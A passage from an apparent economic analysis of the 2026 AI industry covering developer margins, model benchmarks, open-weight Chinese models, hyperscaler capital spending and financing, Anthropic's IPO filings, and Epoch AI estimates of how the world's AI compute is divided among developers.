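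Anthropic's margins look higher than those of a company selling a commodity such as grain. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights a margin of 85%. Compute cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, so that figure must leave out much of the compute bill and probably counts only the cost of serving customers. Patel's estimates give a similar result. If 40% of a developer's compute serves customers, serving them would have cost Anthropic about 19% of its revenue and left a margin of 81%. Anthropic then spent most of that margin on research, staff and other costs, so it reported an operating margin of 11% even though it charged about five times what it cost to serve customers.

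The models are more alike on some tasks than on others. When Amazon (2026) released its model Ergo on December 1, 2026, it published scores for many other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
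| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Amazon's software engineering tasks | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 |

Amazon ran these tests and wants people to use Ergo, but it also published results on which Ergo does badly. On the first two tests, the five models differ so little that a customer would hardly notice. On very long tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeds far more often than GPT-6 Astra and more than three times as often as the other two companies' models. The second premise therefore already holds for some work, but not for the work that probably commands the highest prices. The first premise has problems too, because Google and Amazon both build models and design their own AI chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners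 See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo runs about five times as fast on Amazon's newest chips as in the standard version. Amazon plans to offer the same speed for its partners' models, so it may profit from this advantage through its chips rather than through Ergo.

Nicolas accepts that each model becomes a commodity, but doesn't think developers must therefore lose money. In his view, a developer that always has the next model ready can earn a good margin on each one for a few months, even without a permanent lead. Self-improving AI could also widen the gaps between developers for years before it closes them, since the developer with the most compute would probably improve fastest until there was little left to improve.

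The margin on the newest flagship models is the best test of the zero-profit argument. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have similar systems and keep charging several times the running cost, the argument is wrong about competition. It is right, even before anyone builds superintelligence, if flagship prices start to fall as fast as Luna's did. The prices of older models can't settle the question, because both sides expect them to collapse.

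### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can then run and adapt these "open-weight" models, often without paying the developer. Companies that spend nothing on frontier research can therefore share in the gains from AI.

The most detailed account of American companies' use of Chinese models comes from a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), whose Republican chairmen want companies to use them less. The investigation found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash use the models, though neither had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised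 versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

Anysphere, an American software company, built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. SpaceX has a deal to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Slashdot. Moonshot paid to train the underlying model, but much of the gain went to Anysphere's shareholders.

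These cases show that open models do real work, but they don't show how much of the economy's AI work those models do. The chairmen have a reason to make the use of Chinese models look widespread. DoorDash counted any model family that cost it at least $5,000 to run, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, but a downloaded model may serve millions of people or never be used.

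Open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag may be shorter in finding and exploiting security flaws. The committees report that in September 2026 an American developer judged a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release.

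The supply of cheap Chinese models may not last. According to the committees, their developers lose a great deal of money and rely on state funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), sees the low prices as a way to kill competition. If he is right, prices could rise later. Companies can keep using the weights they already have, but these would slowly fall behind newer models.

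Ergo makes the route less dependent on China. Before its release, the best American open model stood tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. On Amazon's software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, well above the previous generation of closed models (55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Opus 4.8) and well below the current one. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written on Amazon's cloud. That is a fifth of Opus 5's price for reading and about an eighth of its price for writing.

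Amazon keeps its market position when it releases Ergo because it can charge customers for the chips that run the model. Free weights may spread the gains among AI users while Amazon sells more compute.

A stronger reason to doubt that open models will limit concentration is that followers may stay close only because the leaders let them. American security agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had copied capabilities from American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, a method called *distillation*. If a developer keeps its best model for internal research, nobody else has outputs to copy. A seven-month lag also becomes a wider gap in capability when progress speeds up. And an AI developer that wants to automate its research probably needs the best model, even though Airbnb can do without it for customer support.

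The very long tasks in Amazon's tests are therefore better evidence about concentration than customer support is. If an open model matches Fable 5.2's score of 72.6 by about July 2027, the seven-month lag applies to difficult work too, and a lead at the frontier will be hard to keep. If open models keep catching up on short tasks while the gap on long ones grows, ordinary companies will gain from AI, but a few developers will still control the frontier.

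### Railways and fibre

British investors invested heavily in railways in the 1840s. In 1846, Parliament passed 263 acts to set up new railway companies. Promoters never built about a third of the lines it authorised, and railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. But by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway, nearly three times as much as in 1844.

The American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended in a similar way. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables across the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The new owner didn't have to earn back the original cost of the cables, so it could make a profit at prices too low for the old one to survive. Users can therefore gain from investors' losses through lower prices, but only if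 the asset is still useful when the bankruptcy is over.

Railway track and fibre can last for decades, and fibre carries more data when its owner replaces the equipment at the ends. Most of the money in an AI data centre goes into less durable computer hardware, $30 billion of $44 billion in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt example. If the hardware lasts five years, the rest lasts twenty, and both lose value evenly, the data centre is worth $10.5 billion after five years. A cable that lasts 25 years would still have 80% of its value.

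Chips can lose their value before they break. If the compute a dollar buys each year is 1.5 times the previous year's, as it has been on average, the same money buys 7.6 times as much after five years. An old chip is then worth at most 13% of its original price, and less once the buyer counts the cost of electricity. The high rents of 2026 have protected owners of older chips from this, but a crash would probably end the shortage that keeps rents high. Buildings, grid connections and open-weight models would survive a crash, though people would still need working chips to run the models.

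A crash might also leave AI more concentrated. Railway companies merged after the mania, and larger telephone companies bought the remains of several failed networks. If the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 turned into a crash, a developer with plenty of cash could rent chips cheaply and hire researchers from failed rivals. Anthropic has the cash, but its commitments could leave it paying pre-crash prices for compute that newcomers get for less.

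The comparison with railways also leaves out that AI already helps to build the next AI, which matters most to believers in superintelligence. If that feedback became strong enough before the money ran out, the chips could have served their purpose even if they wore out in five years. We could judge the comparison by who used the compute after a crash. AI would have followed the railways if hospitals, universities and small software companies rented most of it. If two or three developers took it over for research, the crash would have removed their rivals and increased their share.

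## How much capital has moved, and who is financing it

Most of the spending on AI data centres goes through four companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capex of $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and about as much as they spent in ten months of 2024. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's spending for the quarter. The other figures in the table come from Fitzgerald, who had to estimate Microsoft's January plan.

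| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

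The companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of the year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the rest includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Google spends nearly all its capital spending on computing infrastructure. Last quarter, about 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to use for six years, so most of what it bought will be fully depreciated by the end of 2032.

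### Three totals that look alike

The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud providers' capital spending to reach $957 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion estimate is close to that total, but it covers AI investment worldwide rather than the capital spending of nine companies.

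| Estimate for 2026 | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of four companies | $720–740 billion | All capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, in any country and for any purpose |
| TrendForce | $957 billion | All capex of the same four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu |
| Goldman Sachs, world | about $1 trillion | AI-related capex of hyperscalers, other listed companies and major private ones |
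| Goldman Sachs, United States | $581 billion | The part of the worldwide total that companies invest in the United States |

TrendForce's total exceeds the four companies' plans by about $230 billion. The gap comes from Oracle, the four Chinese companies, and any difference in how TrendForce counts the first four. Goldman Sachs starts with the American hyperscalers' spending and subtracts what they spent in 2022, because its analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. It then adds other companies' AI-related capex, and the result happens to be close to TrendForce's figure.

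Of the three methods, Goldman Sachs' best measures how much money has moved into AI, because it leaves out what the hyperscalers would probably have spent anyway. Its economists checked the result with two other methods, one based on the profits of companies that benefit from AI investment and the other on government and trade statistics. Both gave about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States. Joseph Briggs, who led the work, warns that some assumptions are hard to verify and that the total may count some leased equipment twice.

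### Venture capital and two very large startups

Most venture capital, the money invested in young private companies, now goes to AI. AI companies took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding in the third quarter, according to data from the research firm Crunchbase cited in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The share was higher in the United States, where AI took a record 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the first three quarters, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026). That is about $427 billion, or 61% of the $698 billion in venture funding worldwide.

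Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports that worldwide venture funding was twice that of a year earlier. There were 23% fewer deals, so the average deal was about 2.6 times as large. Two deals explain much of the increase. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at $965 billion. Together they equal 27% of the world's venture funding for the three quarters.

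Without the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, venture funding seems to have been level during 2026, at a rate far above that of 2025. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture funding in that quarter. If that count is comparable with the $698 billion total for the first three quarters, the first two quarters averaged $264 billion, and funding then fell by about a third. But without the two deals, the first two quarters averaged $170 billion, almost the same as the third.

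Adding venture funding to capex would count some money twice, because a dollar that OpenAI raises and spends on renting chips may also appear in a cloud company's capex.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

OpenAI publishes much less about its finances than Anthropic now does. Its revenue has been below target, according to the Chinese news report *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that OpenAI has also postponed its initial public offering, probably until 2027.

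Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added full third-quarter results. Revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier and 47% above the second quarter's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which exclude stock-based pay and a charitable charge, show an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

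*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's two main reasons for the loss. One is a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other is $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute on long ones. Anthropic spent 29% of its revenue on this short-term compute, so demand for its models must have grown faster than its long-term capacity, or it wanted the chips for research badly enough to overpay. Price cuts and discounts had a smaller effect, reducing revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

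The headline net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of Anthropic's business because most of it came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, when its net loss was about $80 billion.

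Anthropic has not had difficulty raising money so far. On November 19, it sold shares to the public at $83 each in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous IPO record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Some of the money may have gone to existing shareholders, but the sum is large even compared with the $141 billion Anthropic had raised before.

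But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. Its purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. The burden depends heavily on the payment schedule. Rijo describes the commitments as running over the next two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, $895 billion is $45 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay from its current revenue of $68 billion a year, though it would have little left for anything else. Spread over five years, it is $179 billion a year, more than two and a half times that revenue. The actual schedule is probably between these, with larger payments in the earlier years, since chips don't last two decades.

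### From profits to other people's money

Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres out of the profits of their existing businesses. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent roughly $640 billion on capex in the twelve months to September 2026. They had $62 billion of free cash flow, so their operations must have generated about $700 billion in cash. These figures are approximate, partly because some capex consists of leases that companies pay off over several years.

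That remaining $62 billion is down from $209 billion a year earlier and $151 billion in June. The total has fallen by $88 billion since June because free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was that much lower than in the third quarter of 2025, which it replaced in the twelve-month total. Another drop of that size would make the total negative. Amazon accounts for about two fifths of the year's decline, since its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

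The businesses that pay for the chips are also growing more slowly. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, compared with 19% in the first, and some investors fear that people are asking AI models instead of searching. Amazon's advertising revenue also grew 12%, less than analysts expected. If search loses customers to AI, Google will lose some of the money it uses to build AI.

Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between Microsoft and rivals that have to raise more money from outside.

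**Bonds and other loans.** A company borrows to build a data centre and pays interest whether or not it finds customers. Companies with large profits can borrow cheaply. Smaller cloud companies often rely on high-yield bonds, which pay investors more because the borrower is more likely to default.

Under a **lease**, someone else builds the data centre and the hyperscaler promises to rent it for years. The hyperscaler spends little at first, but the promise is much like a debt. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion in obligations from leases that had not yet begun and similar arrangements, and another $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate.

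Meta owns 20% of joint-venture data centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that should cost $41 billion in total, so it has to invest about $8 billion and its partners the other $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether even the $8 billion will appear in Meta's reported capex.

**Chip leasing.** A *special-purpose vehicle* is a company that exists only to hold certain assets and the debt that paid for them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan in June for such a company to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent would repay the lenders. If the chips lost too much value, Broadcom, which helps Google design them, would cover part of the loss on the safer loans. As far as outsiders knew, the deal had not closed at the time.

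**Investment by suppliers.** Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix invested too, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round. CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that Nvidia put $2 billion into CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips.

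A supplier that invests in its customer often knows the business well and can help it through a temporary cash shortage. But if demand is lower than expected, the supplier loses sales and its stake in the customer loses value. Hyperscalers provided 23% of Anthropic's May round, so outside investors supplied most of the money.

Leases and commitments also tie the companies together. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and Google has committed $924 billion to its own suppliers, partly to serve customers such as Anthropic. If Anthropic's customers left, Google could have to pay for chips that nobody is renting. S&P Global Ratings thinks joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and guarantees on the future value of equipment are making credit risk harder to judge (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

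### The autumn falls in AI shares

Investors began to object in late October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its shares fell almost 13% the next day, losing $500 billion of value in the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Investors seem to have favoured companies that could still pay for their data centres from their own cash over those that could not, although Alphabet's search results also disappointed them.

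The market was no better three weeks later, when Anthropic sold its shares. Barmann called it "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory", and American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day trading began. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). So investors were still willing to buy shares in a fast-growing developer even after they had pushed down the share prices of Alphabet and Amazon, which supply much of its compute.

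By mid-November, analysts were also trimming their spending forecasts, while companies that rent out chips had customers lined up for years (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). The largest cut, in early December, was for *neoclouds*, newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale that mainly rent out AI chips. Bloomberg Intelligence reduced its forecast of capex by neoclouds and specialist data centre developers from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It also cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. The reasons were higher interest rates, weak demand for high-yield bonds, and delays in getting permits, power and equipment. Neocloud shares fell together on December 7, CFi.CN reports.

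None of these is a decision by a company to cut spending. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction applied to 2026 and resulted from late deliveries, and OpenAI delayed a share sale, which isn't the same as cancelling a data centre. The four largest spenders last discussed 2027 in late October, before share indexes reached their November lows, and their early comments pointed to higher spending. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought a combined $1 trillion was likely. The companies' next results, probably in late January, will be a better test of whether lower share prices have changed their plans.

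### How long the growth can last

The first step of the claim, that resources are moving into AI, is clearly true of money. The amounts are large on every measure, and they have grown even after subtracting what the hyperscalers spent before the boom. But spending overstates the movement of real resources because part of the increase pays for higher prices. For example, Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute would have cost less under a long contract for the same chips.

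Spending can't keep growing by 84% a year for long. At that rate, the four companies would go from about $730 billion in 2026 to $4.5 trillion in 2029, more than six times the cash their operations now bring in. Slower growth looks affordable for at least another year. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would require $300 billion from outside if cash from operations stays at $700 billion, or $160 billion if it rises by 20%. Dividends and share buybacks would add to that. Raising such large sums looks feasible because Alphabet alone was still worth more than $3 trillion after its worst day, and Anthropic's offering raised half of the $160 billion in a falling market.

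Forecasts for the years after 2027 depend on revenue that doesn't exist yet. In August, S&P expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029. That may be too pessimistic about Microsoft. S&P generally assumes in its models that from 2028 AI revenue will accelerate and capex will grow more slowly. Bloomberg expects capex by hyperscalers and neoclouds to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. TrendForce forecasts 60% growth in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, up from its earlier forecast of 50%.

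Spending would remain very high even with the slowdown. At Bloomberg's growth rates, the four companies would spend about $1 trillion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028. Before the autumn, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would reach 2.8% of US GDP in 2028. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, so 2.8% would have precedent, but those peaks give no reason to expect spending to stay at that level.

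A shortage of finance would hurt neoclouds more than the largest technology companies. Bloomberg's cuts were about 40% for the neoclouds and 2% for Amazon. Neoclouds have to borrow to buy chips before they can rent them out, and they have no income from shopping or advertising to use instead. Some can still find investors. On the day neocloud shares fell in response to the new forecast, CoreWeave announced another $3 billion from the trading firm Jane Street. But if credit stays expensive, mostly companies with large profits of their own will be able to keep building, which could concentrate AI computing power in fewer hands.

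## Who uses the world's AI compute, and for what

Use of compute is harder to measure than ownership, because the leading developers don't publish lists of the chips they run. Using figures on power, spending and data centres, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work.

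### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into H100-equivalents. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would provide 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

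Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's recent sales, and arrives at an estimate of 1.74 million. The main uncertainty is what OpenAI's power figure covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other building systems, the estimate could fall to just over 1 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, which makes the higher figure more credible.

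The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo to its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many of Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, of which Amazon's campus in Indiana probably supplied about 470,000.

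Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI labs use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly through businesses that use Gemini, and 57% of the half Google uses internally. That gives DeepMind 46% of Google's running compute. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's went to its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

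Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives updated estimates for all five developers. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
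| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The world total of 16 million H100-equivalents is lower than the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, because a new chip can spend months in a warehouse or an unfinished data centre. The cloud company CoreWeave used to need about three months to install its hardware, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. The delay matters because the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Chip makers had sold only about 16 million H100-equivalents by three months before the end of the year, and about 12 million by six months before.

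If the typical delay before chips start running was six months, OpenAI's share would be about 15% instead of 11%. Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which would lower the estimates for their labs. Epoch AI's parameters then imply a combined share of about 47% for the five. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total, and these could add as much as four percentage points. The combined share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half.

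### What the other chips do

With a three-month delay, these five companies were using about 10 million H100-equivalents for something other than frontier AI work. Meta used around 800,000 of them for its main business, especially *recommendation systems*, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each person sees. These systems are large models of the same general type as those behind chatbots. Meta credits them with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising, so a 1% increase would be worth $2 billion a year, enough to rent about 170,000 H100-equivalents at late-2025 prices. A frontier developer that wants Meta's chips has to offer more than Meta gains from using them this way.

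Google used up to 1.8 million chips for search, maps, translation, self-driving cars and outside cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so the table already counts some of these chips.

That leaves at least 7 million, nearly half of the world total, and Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. The likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Ownership data don't help much, because Epoch AI lists the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips as "Other". Some of this compute is Chinese and out of reach for American developers. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* puts China's share of AI supercomputing capacity at about 15%.

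At the end of 2025, then, compute had moved into AI much faster than it had moved to a few frontier developers.

### How long the two leaders can gain share

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world total and both rates continued. Their share would grow by a third each year, so after *t* years it would be

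20% × (4/3)^t.

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Their share of new compute rises even faster.

| Year | Share of all compute at the end of the year | Share of the compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

If present growth rates continued, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 95% of the compute the world added in the fifth year, leaving almost none of it for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. In the sixth year they would need 112%, more than the world would add. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it is more useful for showing when present growth rates must end than for predicting the two companies' share in 2030. Taking over existing chips could also be slow, since cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts.

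OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's total compute only until they control nearly all of it, and they would reach that limit sooner if the total grew more slowly. Patel's forecast that they will control most usable compute by the end of 2028 assumes that their power capacity triples each year while the world's doubles, according to The AI Corner. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Bloomberg's forecast of 40% growth in capex for 2027 implies a similar rate of compute growth that year. If the world total grew 2.25-fold a year while OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling theirs each year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in about two and a half years.

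Once frontier developers use nearly all the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to add about four times as much compute each year as the year before. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year, so capital spending would have to roughly triple each year (4/1.3 ≈ 3.1). If compute per dollar rises 50% a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, spending would still have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

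If capex is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach roughly $3 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, and $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is between a sixth and a quarter of current world output, which is about $110 trillion a year. Total world investment, including housing, roads and factories, is now about a quarter of output. Another year at the same pace would take capex to at least $50 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

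The alternative is slower growth in compute, which needn't stop progress. If capex stopped growing after a year in which the world's compute had tripled, the total would still grow about 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.6-fold in the year after, ignoring chips that wear out. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms, but they would lose the fast growth in compute that has driven much of their progress so far.

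### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Half of its compute at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

Anthropic spent an even larger share of its compute budget on research. Epoch AI reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Its revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40% imply that inference cost about $2.7 billion, so research took 60% of the compute bill. The figures come from press reports shortly before the end of the year, so the final numbers may differ a little.

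Anthropic's IPO filing has better data for 2026. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of that cost came from serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is under $3 billion, or about 18% of revenue, which fits the 85% margin in Palazzolo's headline.

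The share of Anthropic's compute spending that serves customers seems to have fallen from 40% to less than a third, even though the company earned more than three times as much in six months as in all of 2025. This supports Patel's view that developers will put the gains from higher revenue per chip into research. But Anthropic's spending on inference still roughly doubled on an annual basis while the rest of its compute spending tripled, so the smaller share doesn't show that it turned customers away to do more research.

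Outsiders know much less about the other three. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, compared with $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100-equivalents for research. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. If half goes to the cloud business, only 10% is left for search, advertising and the Gemini app, which seems too little. There is no reliable split for Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI.

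By a rough estimate from these figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together used about 2.6 million H100-equivalents for frontier research at the end of 2025, or 16% of the world's AI compute. The share would have been 26% if Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had used all their chips for research. Most of the world's AI compute therefore went to other uses. The claim that developers use their compute to build more capable systems instead of serving customers is mostly true of Anthropic and half true of OpenAI.

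### When inference is research

Developers also run models for their own purposes. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer trains it on the attempts that succeed, so each attempt is inference done for training. The same is true when models write training data, and when agents write a developer's code or run its experiments.

Suppose a developer uses 35% of its chips to serve customers, 40% to train models and 25% to run AI agents for its own researchers. It then uses 60% of its chips for inference and 65% for research, because the agents count toward both. People could cite the first figure to argue that the developer is mainly a service business, and the second to argue that it isn't.

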